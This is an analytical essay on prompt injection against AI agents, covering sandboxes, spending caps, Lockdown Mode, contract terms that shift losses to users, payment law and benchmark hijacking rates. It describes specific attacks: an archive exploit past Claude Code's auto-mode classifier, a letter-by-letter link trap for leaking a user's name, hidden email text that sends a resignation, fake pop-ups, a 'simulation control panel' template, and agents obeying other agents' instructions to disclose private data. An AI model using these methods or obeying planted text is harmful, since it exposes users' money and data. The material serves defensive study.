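### Sandboxes, spending caps and Lockdown Mode

Sandboxing limits the damage without changing how the agent plans. The agent runs in a container or virtual machine that holds only what the task needs and can reach only certain network addresses. Willison endorsed sandboxing in August 2026 after the security researcher Johann Rehberger broke auto mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a classifier approves or denies the agent's actions. Rehberger tricked the agent into unpacking an archive and running code that silently loaded a malicious file from it. He says the attack works 80% of the time. In a few runs Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode denied the command.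 He advised running unattended coding agents in a sandbox and keeping passwords and keys out of it.

A coding agent can do much of its work in such a sandbox. An email assistant gets less protection, because it can't do its job unless the mailbox is inside the sandbox.

Rules written in ordinary code can have holes too. Anthropic let Claude's page-fetching tool open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. This was meant to stop hostile text from making Claude put private data into a new address. But Ayush Paul built a trap website that had a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. Anthropic closed the hole by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages, though honest users might want it to do that.

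A spending cap is the agent's version of the refund limit. Suppose a company lets its agent pay up to $2,000 a day and someone checks the bank statement once a week. An attacker who takes full control of the agent can steal at most $14,000 before anyone looks. Checking daily would reduce that to $2,000, so the protection depends as much on how often someone checks as on the cap. The drawback is that a person has to handle any invoice above the limit.

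The most prominent commercial product of this kind is Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT. OpenAI launched it in February 2026 for business, education and healthcare plans (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*) and began extending it to personal accounts in June. It restricts the part of the trifecta that lets data out. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting limits browsing to cached copies of web pages and disables agent mode, deep research and file downloads, but users can still upload files.

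On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode also blocks actions in connected apps and live access to outside services when these conflict with its protections. ChatGPT's personal finance and shopping-agent features stop working. In larger organisations, administrators choose which apps and actions remain available. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a user can switch it off for a single chat. OpenAI warns on its help page that hostile text in a cached page or an uploaded file can still produce a wrong answer, and that data theft remains possible.

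Lockdown Mode shows that a major company will sell a restricted product, but it is weak evidence that restriction will become the norm. OpenAI called the setting unnecessary for most users and designed it for people such as executives and security teams. Willison (2026) welcomed it because its rules don't rely on an AI system's judgement, but he also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against determined data thieves. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* reported that when personal accounts got the setting, OpenAI described prompt injection in its FAQ as "not currently a major risk". OpenAI now calls it "a known security risk" on its help page. If the limits inconvenienced customers little, OpenAI could have made them the default. It is also unclear whether such limits can last given the demand for more autonomous agents.

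### An assistant that reads email and pays invoices

A small company's assistant might read the shared mailbox, answer suppliers' questions and pay their invoices from the company's account. Anyone can write to that mailbox, including an attacker who wants the company's contracts, one who wants a payment to his own account, and one who poses as a supplier whose bank details have changed. The assistant has all of Meta's three properties, so every design has to restrict it in some way.

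| Design | What it blocks | What the assistant can no longer do alone |
|---|---|---|
| No outgoing messages | Forwarding contracts to a stranger; payments still go through | Answer suppliers |
| Rule of Two, trusted senders only | Hostile text from strangers, but not from a supplier's hijacked mailbox | Handle a new supplier's invoice |
| Rule of Two, a person confirms | Any payment or message that the person recognises as wrong | Pay or reply overnight |
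| CaMeL, with payments only to accounts on file | Steps missing from the plan, and payments to unknown accounts | Pay a new supplier, or do whatever an email asks |
| Sandbox | Access to other files, passwords and systems | Very little, but payments still go through |
| Spending cap | Large losses | Pay large invoices |
| Lockdown Mode, personal account | Most routes by which data could leave | Act in the mailbox or the bank; it can still summarise uploaded invoices |

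The CaMeL row needs explaining because an invoice comes from outside the company but has to influence a payment. Nikolaou and colleagues give a sample rule under which the payment tool never runs with a recipient or an amount taken from untrusted text. Applied strictly, that rule would stop the assistant from paying any invoice whose amount appears only in the invoice itself. The company could get round this by using its own records. The plan would extract the supplier's name and the amount, look up the supplier's account in the company's register, compare the amount with the purchase order and pay only if they match. The false notice of new bank details would then have no effect, because the account number never comes from an email. A business that orders everything in advance would lose little, but one that receives bills from plumbers and couriers without a purchase order would need a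 person to handle them.

Designs that try to infer whether a payment is legitimate have more trouble. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to pay Alice without giving her account number. The agent has to get the number from a tool, so outside data shapes the payment although the user authorised it. Guardrails that measure how far outside text influenced an action can wrongly flag such a payment as an attack. One, AttriGuard, blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and only 36.3% of matched unauthorised ones, although that difference could be due to chance.

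Withholding tools entirely can leave even more tasks unfinished. *The Same Zero* (2026) used AgentDojo's banking tasks to test a filter that limits which tools the agent can use. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks. With no defence, it completed 86.6%, and only 4.3% of attacks succeeded. With the paper's own defence, it completed 79.7%, and 0.5% of attacks succeeded. All three successful attacks were password changes, which the company in this example could forbid.

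### Attacks that stay inside the permitted task

The main objection to this reply is that an attacker doesn't always need a forbidden action. Suppose the company asks its assistant each morning which messages are urgent. A stranger's email tells the model that the tax office's final demand is a duplicate the owner has already dealt with, and the model leaves the demand out of its summary. The assistant has done only what the plan allowed. It has sent nothing and paid nobody, so caps, payee lists and tags have nothing to check.

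Or suppose the company asks the assistant to order paper from the cheapest of three approved suppliers. If one quotation contains text that makes the quarantined model misreport the other prices, the order goes to a supplier that is on the list and under the price cap but isn't the cheapest.

Foerster and colleagues demonstrated an attack of this type, which they call Branch Steering. The agent's plans allowed for cookie pop-ups, so they hid a fake one inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and landed on the attacker's site. Checking the page's underlying code stopped the attack for some kinds of advertisement but not others. They also altered an advertisement's pixels to fool the model that reads the screen, which got past their strongest check, in which a second model reviewed the first one's answer.

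Some ordinary requests let a stranger's text determine what the agent does. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and deferred to the content, as in "do what this message asks", than when the user specified the action. They argue that people typically delegate at least some of the details. In Debenedetti and colleagues' own evaluation of CaMeL, one of the two successful attacks involved such a task, a payment directed by a document. They place that attack outside those that CaMeL is meant to stop. *The LLMbda Calculus*, which reports this, presents such cases as a limit of data-tracking defences in general rather than a weakness of one design. Rules about where data came from cannot help when the user has asked the agent to follow the document's instructions.

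Supporters of limits can answer that the attacker has still lost most of his options, because he can only choose among steps already in the plan. Foerster and colleagues argue that exploiting those steps gets harder as the stakes rise. Fooling a routine that closes pop-ups takes one false answer, while redirecting a transfer of funds would take several coordinated ones. Better plans narrow the attacker's choices further. If the assistant passes each quotation to the quarantined model separately, an attacker who controls one quotation can falsify its price but cannot alter the others. The interpreter could also list the sender and subject of every new message without using a model, so an attacker could not hide a tax demand, although the owner would then have to read the list.

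They can also point out that human clerks make the same mistakes. Fraudsters sent false invoices long before there were agents, and companies responded with purchase orders and telephone checks and accepted some losses. An agent that does no worse than a clerk would be good enough to sell. The comparison is reasonable for one company but less so across many, because thousands of copies of an agent are much more alike than clerks are, so a trick that works on one copy will probably work on most of them. The cost of an error also depends on the task: buying paper from the wrong approved supplier wastes a few dollars, while a missed tax demand could cost the company far more than the agent's daily spending cap.

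## The case that firms will leave the losses with users and customers

The second reply to the argument that firms must build for attackers is that a firm has little reason to prevent its agents from being hijacked if it does not bear the losses. If an assistant leaves a tax demand out of its summary, the business owner pays the penalty, and the company that sold the assistant normally pays nothing. Such a firm can offer broad access with mediocre defences and rely on risk shifting, which means arranging contracts, warnings or approvals so that users or business customers bear the loss and the firm's own share, *s* in the profit formula, stays close to zero.

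### What users agree to

The section on agents in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) makes users responsible for the actions agents take on their behalf. Users must also supervise the agent as closely as the task requires, monitor their accounts and "promptly raise any errors with the relevant financial institution or payment provider". The section does not distinguish between an agent that misunderstood its user and one that followed an attacker's instructions. A victim could argue that a payment ordered by an attacker was not made on his behalf, but he would have to win that argument to avoid responsibility under the terms.

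Other companies use similar wording. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for "all Actions" and require them not to rely on any action without independently confirming its accuracy, which is difficult once the agent has sent an email. Microsoft's Copilot terms (2025) make users "solely responsible" for the assistant's actions and their consequences, and refer them to their bank or card issuer for payment disputes. The terms also describe Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only", wording that Microsoft planned to revise, according to ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms*.

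Standard contract terms are no more lenient for business customers. Under the additional terms for the business edition of Google's *Gemini Enterprise*, the customer is solely responsible for configuring agents, authorising their access and supervising them, and "for all actions they perform".

Loyal Agents, a project that wants agent providers to accept duties such as loyalty and care, compared the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. It found that all four shift risk to the user and that paying for a subscription made no material difference. OpenAI and xAI, which makes Grok, go further in their business contracts and deny that they are the customer's agent in the legal sense, a role that normally carries duties of loyalty and care.

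Companies also cap what they will pay. In the table below, ChatGPT's cap comes from OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) for individuals in the United States, Gemini's from Loyal Agents, and Perplexity's from *Liability Cap*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks platforms' contracts. The last column assumes a $20 monthly subscription.

| Product | Cap on the company's liability | Most a user could recover from a $10,000 theft |
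|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $240 |
| Claude | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $120 |
| Gemini | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater | $240 |
| Perplexity | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $120 |

These caps limit only successful claims, and a user who accepted the service "as is" may have no claim at all. For small losses, the time and expense of claiming protect the company more than the cap does. OpenAI's US terms send most disputes to individual arbitration and rule out class actions, although a user can still go to a small claims court or opt out of arbitration within 30 days. In the earlier example, attackers take $200 each from 10,000 users. If one victim in a hundred made a claim and recovered the full amount, the company would pay $20,000 of a $2 million loss.

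Some terms also cover harm to other people. Anthropic's US terms require users to indemnify the company (cover its costs) when claims arise from their use of the service or from actions the service takes. Under this wording, if a hijacked agent emailed malware to a user's clients and one of them sued Anthropic, the user would owe Anthropic its legal costs, as far as the law allows. Microsoft has a similar clause for Copilot, while OpenAI requires indemnity only from businesses.

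### How an approval prompt moves the loss

An approval prompt asks the user to confirm an action before the agent takes it. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, requires explicit permission before it logs in or completes a purchase, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*. Such prompts stop some attacks. OpenAI's automated attacker, a model trained to find successful injections, planted an email whose hidden text made an agent send the user's resignation to his chief executive when he had asked only for an out-of-office reply. After an update, the agent detected the hidden text and asked the user how to proceed, a question almost anyone would answer correctly.

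A forged invoice is harder for the user to catch. Suppose the agent asks, "Pay Hartley Supplies $1,840?" The supplier is real and the company owes that amount, but the attacker has substituted his own account number, which the prompt doesn't show. The user has no reason to object, so he clicks. He could otherwise have said that an outsider made the agent pay, but the company's records now show that he approved the payment, and the contract had told him to review it, so the responsibility falls on him.

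Even without a prompt, the records tend to show the user as the person who acted. United Nations University's *Perplexity Comet*, a security assessment, notes that a hijacked browser agent uses the user's own authentication, so other systems treat its actions as legitimate user activity. Contract law adds to the user's difficulty, because nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can make a binding contract for someone who never looked at the terms.

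So a company can have an honest safety reason for adding a confirmation dialogue and still benefit when blame shifts to the user. The dialogue costs far less than retraining a model. How much it protects users depends on how often they read it, and a company that bears none of the losses has little reason to measure that.

### Scams, social engineering and shared responsibility

Before comparing hijacked agents to deceived customer-service workers, OpenAI had likened prompt injection to scams and social engineering on the web, which nobody has fully solved either. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls this misleading. Scams exploit human inattention, trust and haste, which people can learn to resist, whereas prompt injection exploits the architecture of language models, which only the developer can fix. The article argues that by equating the two,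 OpenAI shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

The best argument for The Decoder's view is the old principle in the economics of law that a loss should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. A user can't see white text in an email and can't retrain the model. A developer who fixes a weakness protects every user.

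OpenAI has a reasonable defence too. Its comparison concerns how the attacks work, and it led the company to recommend controls that developers have to build. Users' choices also affect the risk. OpenAI advises them to keep the agent logged out where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". The last suggestion fits Ma and colleagues' finding that attacks succeed more often when the user defers to the content. But being able to hand over the whole inbox is what makes the product worth buying, so users who follow this advice give up part of what they paid for.

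The comparison with employees doesn't help OpenAI much. When a swindler fools a clerk, the clerk's employer usually takes the loss. A user who gives an agent its tasks resembles that employer, but OpenAI trained the agent, updates it and can withdraw it, as a staffing agency can withdraw a temporary worker. A client whose temporary worker repeatedly fell for the same trick would eventually blame the agency.

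The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026) sets out the industry's position more fully. The Forum, an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, calls agent security "a shared responsibility". It says model developers should train against prompt injection and help others add safeguards. Deployers, the businesses that offer agents to users, should isolate the agents, limit their access and monitor them. The Forum also gives some responsibility to toolmakers and the websites that agents visit. Users decide what to connect, and the Forum argues that the potential damage from a failure "scales directly" with the trust and permissions they have granted.

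This division is practical. Cloud computing companies have long told customers that the provider secures the data centre and customers secure their own settings. No developer can know whether a given company's assistant needs to open the payroll folder, and a deployer who keeps it out of that folder limits the damage whichever model the assistant uses. The Forum also admits that approval prompts may create an "illusion of oversight" if users click through them, which weakens its members' case for relying on user supervision.

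The brief divides the work but fails to divide the losses. Under the companies' terms, users bear most of the loss, although they understand the system least. The cloud comparison also fails at one point. A customer who leaves a cloud folder open to the public has made a mistake, but when an agent obeys a hostile email, the customer may have set everything up as instructed, and the part that failed belongs to the developer.

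### Who pays when an agent makes a bad purchase

The AI company is rarely the only business involved in a payment. If an attacker makes an agent reveal a credit card number and then uses the number himself, Regulation Z, the US federal rule on consumer credit, limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The card networks' policies usually reduce that to zero. The card issuer refunds the customer and often recovers the money from the merchant.

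A purchase by the hijacked agent itself is a harder case, because the user gave it the card. The official commentary on Regulation E, which covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, could support holding either the user or the bank liable. If a consumer gives his card to a relative or co-worker who spends more than he agreed to, the consumer is fully liable until he tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. But if a thief gets the card or its code through fraud, the transfer is unauthorised and the bank bears most of the loss if the consumer reports it in time. A hijacked agent resembles both cases, because the user trusted it with the card and a criminal took control of it by deceit. The regulation refers to "persons", which an AI agent is not, and ConductAtlas judges that it is still unclear how AI companies, card networks and issuers share responsibility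 for unwanted agent purchases.

| What happens | Likely result for a US consumer |
|---|---|
| An attacker obtains the card number and uses it himself | Refund, because the use is unauthorised |
| A hijacked agent buys gift cards without asking | Unclear; the user gave the agent the card |
| The user approves a purchase from a fake shop | Authorised, but he can dispute goods that never arrive |
| The user approves a bank transfer to a thief | Usually no refund |
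| The agent buys the wrong printer with no attacker involved | The shop's returns policy decides |

Bank transfers are the worst case for American users because Regulation E generally doesn't cover a payment that the customer made himself, even if someone tricked him into it. In Britain, banks have had to reimburse most people who are deceived into sending a domestic bank transfer since October 2024, up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. But the rule covers customers who were themselves deceived. If only the agent was deceived and the user never saw the payment, he would probably have to argue that it was unauthorised instead.

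The small company whose assistant pays invoices has less protection, because Regulation E covers only consumers' accounts. Under the rules that most US states apply to business transfers, a company can bear the loss even from a payment it never authorised, if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. The company can avoid the loss by proving that the thief did not get in through its own staff or systems, but a hijacked assistant is one of its systems.

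### Tokens and signed mandates

The payment industry has started to build rules for agents. Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, both announced in April 2025, replace the card number with a token, a substitute number that works only for a particular agent and within limits the user sets. A thief can do little with a stolen token. In October 2025 Visa added a protocol that lets merchants recognise approved agents.

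Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, focuses on proving what the user wanted. A user who is present sees the items and the price and signs a "cart mandate", a digital record that nobody can alter without invalidating the signature. A user who will be away signs an "intent mandate" beforehand, for instance to buy running shoes for under $120, and the agent may buy once it finds a match. The merchant and the card issuer can later check the purchase against the mandate.

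These records could help either side in a dispute. If the hijacked agent buys a $900 watch, the user can prove he never allowed it. If hostile text on a page steers the agent to a fake shop that charges $119 for shoes, the purchase satisfies the mandate, and the user's own signature is evidence against him. He would have to rely on the ordinary rules about goods that don't arrive or don't match their description. A narrow mandate protects the user well, but writing one requires him to do more of the shopping himself.

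### Cash machines in Britain and the United States

The best historical evidence that these rules affect security comes from cash machines. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, compared American and British practice in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993). In *Judd v. Citibank*, a New York case of 1980, a customer denied making withdrawals that appeared in the bank's computer records, and the judge believed the customer. Federal rules also required American banks to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was responsible. British banks insisted that their systems were reliable and told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were mistaken or lying, or that a relative had used the card.

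The British systems had serious faults. One large bank stored the encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without tying it to the account number, so a criminal could write a victim's account number onto his own card and withdraw the victim's money with his own PIN. Anderson found that most frauds relied on blunders like this or on dishonest staff, while designers had concentrated on preventing sophisticated attacks on the encryption.

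In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson argued that British banks grew careless because customers could seldom prove their case, and fraud eventually spread. American banks spent less on security than European banks but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. So the liability rule seems to have affected what the banks bought more than how much they spent. A bank that wins disputes by claiming its machines are infallible has a reason not to look for faults, since each fault it finds would help the next customer who disputes a charge. Anderson also cited an estimate that false claims under the American rule cost an average US bank only about $15,000 a year.

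The comparison covers a few countries that differed in other ways, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap came from liability. It also fits agents imperfectly. AI companies publish tests in which attackers hijack their products, whereas the British banks denied that such failures happened. An American bank that refunded a withdrawal could also repair its own cash machine, but a bank that refunds a hijacked agent's purchase can't retrain the model. It can refuse payments from agents, cap them or insist on tokens and mandates. So if card law puts the losses on banks and merchants, the most likely result is tighter limits on agents' spending, which supports the first reply more than the argument for robust models.

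### What limits the strategy

Consumer law already prevents companies from applying the same contract everywhere. The version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the European Economic Area and Switzerland keeps the clause on "all Actions", but it preserves customers' statutory rights, accepts some liability for foreseeable losses and lets them sue in their local courts. It still caps liability at six months' fees or €100, except where the law forbids this. European rules on digital services also require reasonable security, but the standard remedies are to correct the service, reduce the price or end the contract, and refunding a $20 subscription would not cover a customer's $10,000 loss.

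The revised Product Liability Directive goes further in some respects. EU member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of negligence. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements when judging whether a product is defective. A manufacturer can't avoid liability because an outsider exploited the defect, can't exclude liability by contract, and can't make a defective product safe merely by warning about it.

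But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. If a hijacked agent deletes a family's photographs, the family may have a claim. If it sends the family's savings to a thief, the loss is probably purely economic, which the directive doesn't cover. A breach of privacy alone doesn't trigger liability either, and companies can't claim for their own losses. The directive therefore gives the least protection against theft of money and theft of data, the two harms that prompt injection is best known for.

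No court appears to have decided who bears the loss when an outsider hijacks an agent, but there have been related disputes. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. No attacker was involved, but the ruling suggests that a business using an agent will be liable to its own customers even if its supplier has disclaimed responsibility. Bloomberg's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) describes Amazon's lawsuit over whether Perplexity's Comet must disclose that it is shopping for a person.

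Large customers may do more than the courts to shift losses onto AI companies, because they can refuse to sign contracts. From 2023 onwards, businesses that feared copyright lawsuits over AI output won promises of legal protection. OpenAI's current terms promise to cover API and enterprise customers against claims that the output infringes intellectual property, unless the customer disabled or ignored OpenAI's safety features. A similar promise to cover losses from hijacked agents would give the company a direct interest in preventing attacks, and a similar exception would push customers to keep its restrictions switched on.

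The standard business terms are less generous. They exclude indirect and consequential damages for both sides, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, and OpenAI accepts no liability to business customers for beta services, which can include new features while companies are still learning how attackers abuse them. A bank or a hospital chain can negotiate better terms in private, but these help the model's other customers only if they require a more robust model rather than a larger payout after an attack.

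## Have models become harder to hijack since agents went on sale?

Limiting what agents can do and writing contracts that leave customers with the losses both protect a company whose models are easy to hijack. If models got better at ignoring planted instructions, companies could relax the limits and there would be fewer losses to assign. By most published measures models are getting better, and attackers now rarely hijack the leading ones in standard tests. But most of those tests use attacks that people collected, or programs developed, against earlier models. By September 2026 Gray Swan had trained a stronger attacker for coding tasks, and more than 90% of its attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded when no extra safeguards were running.

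### How developers raise resistance

Developers first teach the model an order of authority. The developer's standing instructions outrank the user's request, which outranks anything in a web page, email or file. Since all of these arrive in one stream, the model has to learn the order from examples. One example might pair a request to summarise a page with a page that contains an order to email out a password, and reward the model for summarising the page without obeying the order. Other examples have to reward the model for following harmless directions that the user wants followed, such as the steps in a setup guide, or it would learn to ignore documents altogether.

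People can write only so many examples, so laboratories also use adversarial training, in which a second AI model plays the attacker. It writes hostile text, receives a reward whenever the target model obeys, and learns which wording works. The target then trains on the successful attacks until it resists them while still finishing the user's task, and the attacker has to find new ones. OpenAI's attacker is GPT-Red, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the resistance of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released that September, to a scaled-up version of this training.

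Training of this kind may teach a model the habits of one attacker more than general caution. On OpenAI's own GPT-Red tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% before, so its failure rate fell about 18-fold. On a Gray Swan benchmark that draws on attacks by human red teamers, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 8.5%, only a threefold drop. The two tests count successes differently, but OpenAI's figures would imply a 14-fold drop over 15 attempts if attempts were independent. The earlier finding that a defence can get worse when its training attacks are too alike is consistent with this explanation.

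Other protections work outside the model. Anthropic runs prompt injection probes in many of its products. They inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. Auto mode pairs these probes with the classifier that approves or denies the agent's actions, so an attacker has to get past both. OpenAI's coding agent has a similar check called Auto-review, in which a second model judges commands that would run outside the sandbox.

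These outer layers have sometimes reduced successful attacks more than better models have. When Anthropic tested its browser agent around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it gave an attacker program 100 attempts per environment. Anthropic reported that, without safeguards, 13.8% of attacks succeeded against the older Claude Sonnet 4 and 8.0% against Opus 4.5. Its existing safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.5 only to 7.6%, but an improved set cut it to 1.4%. Replacing the model reduced the rate by a factor of 1.7, and adding the improved safeguards reduced it by a further factor of almost six.

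### The competition published in March 2026

The broadest comparison across companies comes from a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models from nine developers. In the contest's 41 scenarios, agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Each participant controlled one passage that the agent would read, such as the body of a marketing email, and knew which harmful action to aim for. The organisers hid the models' names. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in most scenarios an AI grader also checked that the final answer did not reveal the attack.

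Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, participants broke 13 with Opus 4.5 and all 37 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that used tools were the easiest to hijack, with 4.8% of attempts succeeding, followed by agents operating a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

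Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, because real attackers seldom see the agent's conversation or know its tools. But participants kept succeeding against every model at a roughly constant pace, so they weren't running out of ideas. Even a 0.5% success rate is high for an agent that opens thousands of emails.

The competition offers little evidence that companies can make models more resistant just by making them more capable. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the attack success rate and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was −0.31, with a p-value of 0.3, so chance could easily have produced it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the more capable models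 did resist better. The researchers conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than its models' general ability. But with only 13 models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link remains possible.

Training a model specifically to resist injection did not guarantee a good result either. Meta's SecAlign-70B, which was trained this way, was more vulnerable than the Claude and GPT models, whose developers could train with far more than one published method.

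The researchers also replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model in the contest and two others. Of these attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because participants had developed some of the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none on Gemini 3 Pro.

In the replay, attacks also transferred mainly from well-protected models to weaker ones. The 44 attacks in the collection that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who learns to beat the best-protected model can therefore use the same attacks against much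 of the market.

### From Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5

The contest tested models from 2025. Results since then come mostly from the companies' own system cards, and they do not show steady progress. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood every attack in a coding test, according to VentureBeat. When it operated a computer screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the attacker got through in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts. Opus 4.5 had a higher single-attempt rate, 28.0%, but the attacker got through in the same share of scenarios within 200 attempts.

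Some newer models were also easier to hijack than the ones they replaced. VentureBeat notes that Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, did worse than Opus 4.7 in coding, as Anthropic acknowledged in its system card. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 for robustness, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking, so the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, 2026, and published results for it and three other recent models. Anthropic offers the most capable of the four, Mythos 5, only to vetted customers. Each cell below gives the share of attempts that succeeded, first without extra safeguards and then with them. The safeguards were probes for coding and computer use, and auto mode for the browser. All the models reasoned at length before acting.

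| Task | Attempts | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 7.03%, then 2.09% | 0.56%, then 0.18% | 0.31%, then 0.09% | 0.45%, then 0.41% |
| Computer use | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 7.14%, then 5.11% | 0.54%, then 0.25% | 2.25%, then 1.46% | 0.82%, then 0.46% |
| Browser | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 31.5%, then 0.08% | 3.70%, then 0% | 0.93%, then 0% | 29.7%, then 0% |

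Opus 5 was much harder to hijack than Opus 4.8 on every task. In the browser, attackers succeeded in 81 of the 129 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in 11 against Opus 5, which came eight weeks later. Mythos 5 is much more capable than Opus 4.8, but attackers did almost as well against it in the browser. Sonnet 5 is less capable than both and was the hardest of all to hijack there. This agrees with the competition's finding that robustness depends more on how a company trains a model than on how capable the model is.

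Opus 4.8 was harder to hijack in coding when it reasoned first, with an attack success rate of 7.03% compared with 17.44% without reasoning, but it was easier to hijack in the browser (31.5% compared with 17.8%).

Anthropic built and ran the browser test itself. Gray Swan supplied the attacker for the coding test, a version of its Shade program, but tuned it on earlier models, so Opus 5 faced attacks suited to its predecessors. If those included Opus 4.8, the table exaggerates Opus 5's improvement over it.

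The July figures also contained an error. Anthropic disclosed in September that Gray Swan had labelled some runs "without thinking" when the models were reasoning. Correcting the labels raised the rate for Opus 5 without reasoning in computer use from 0.39% to 3.57%. Nobody outside the two companies could have noticed the error from the published tables. The table above uses only runs with reasoning, so it isn't affected.

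### The Gray Swan benchmark

Comparisons between companies depend mainly on the indirect injection benchmark that Gray Swan built with other laboratories and the British and American government AI institutes. It replays attacks from the public contests, using those that worked on many models. Between July and September, Gray Swan updated the collection from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and about 1,800 attacks. The table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The September values for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI, and the rest come from Anthropic.

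| Model | July 2026 edition | September 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | |
| Claude Fable 5 | | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | | 9.2% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | |

In July, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. Single attempts against the two less capable versions of GPT-5.6 succeeded 30.4% and 43.9% of the time. Safeguards are unlikely to explain the difference, since Gray Swan tested the Claude models without protection against injection, while the other companies' public services may have had some.

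The benchmark has a bias that could favour a well-protected model. Gray Swan keeps attacks that work on many models, so it would probably discard an attack that works only on Claude. In September, Anthropic also excluded from its comparison the models that red teamers had attacked in the contests that produced the collection, because attacks work better on the models they were designed for. This makes the comparison fair among the remaining models, but their scores measure resistance to attackers who have never practised on them.

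Opus 5's rate rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, less than six weeks later. The new scenarios and attacks presumably caused the increase, although Gray Swan also tested the model somewhat differently the second time. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose by a smaller proportion, so the gap between the two models shrank from tenfold to less than sixfold. Computer use remains the weak point. Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's top publicly available model from September, failed in 4.1% of computer-use scenarios within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and none in tool use.

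OpenAI also ran a kind of test the contests did not cover, giving agents a browsing task in an environment with a message board where other agents had supposedly left instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% does not show how often it would happen in ordinary use. Of two other models in Astra's generation, GPT-6 Luna never followed the instructions and GPT-6 Sol did in 11% of the runs in which it found the board.

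### How much a score of zero allows

The browser-agent result that attracted the most attention in July was that no prompt injection attempts succeeded against Opus 5 running with auto mode. Without safeguards, 3.7% succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* described the zero as a big deal, given that OpenAI had admitted months earlier that the problem might never go away.

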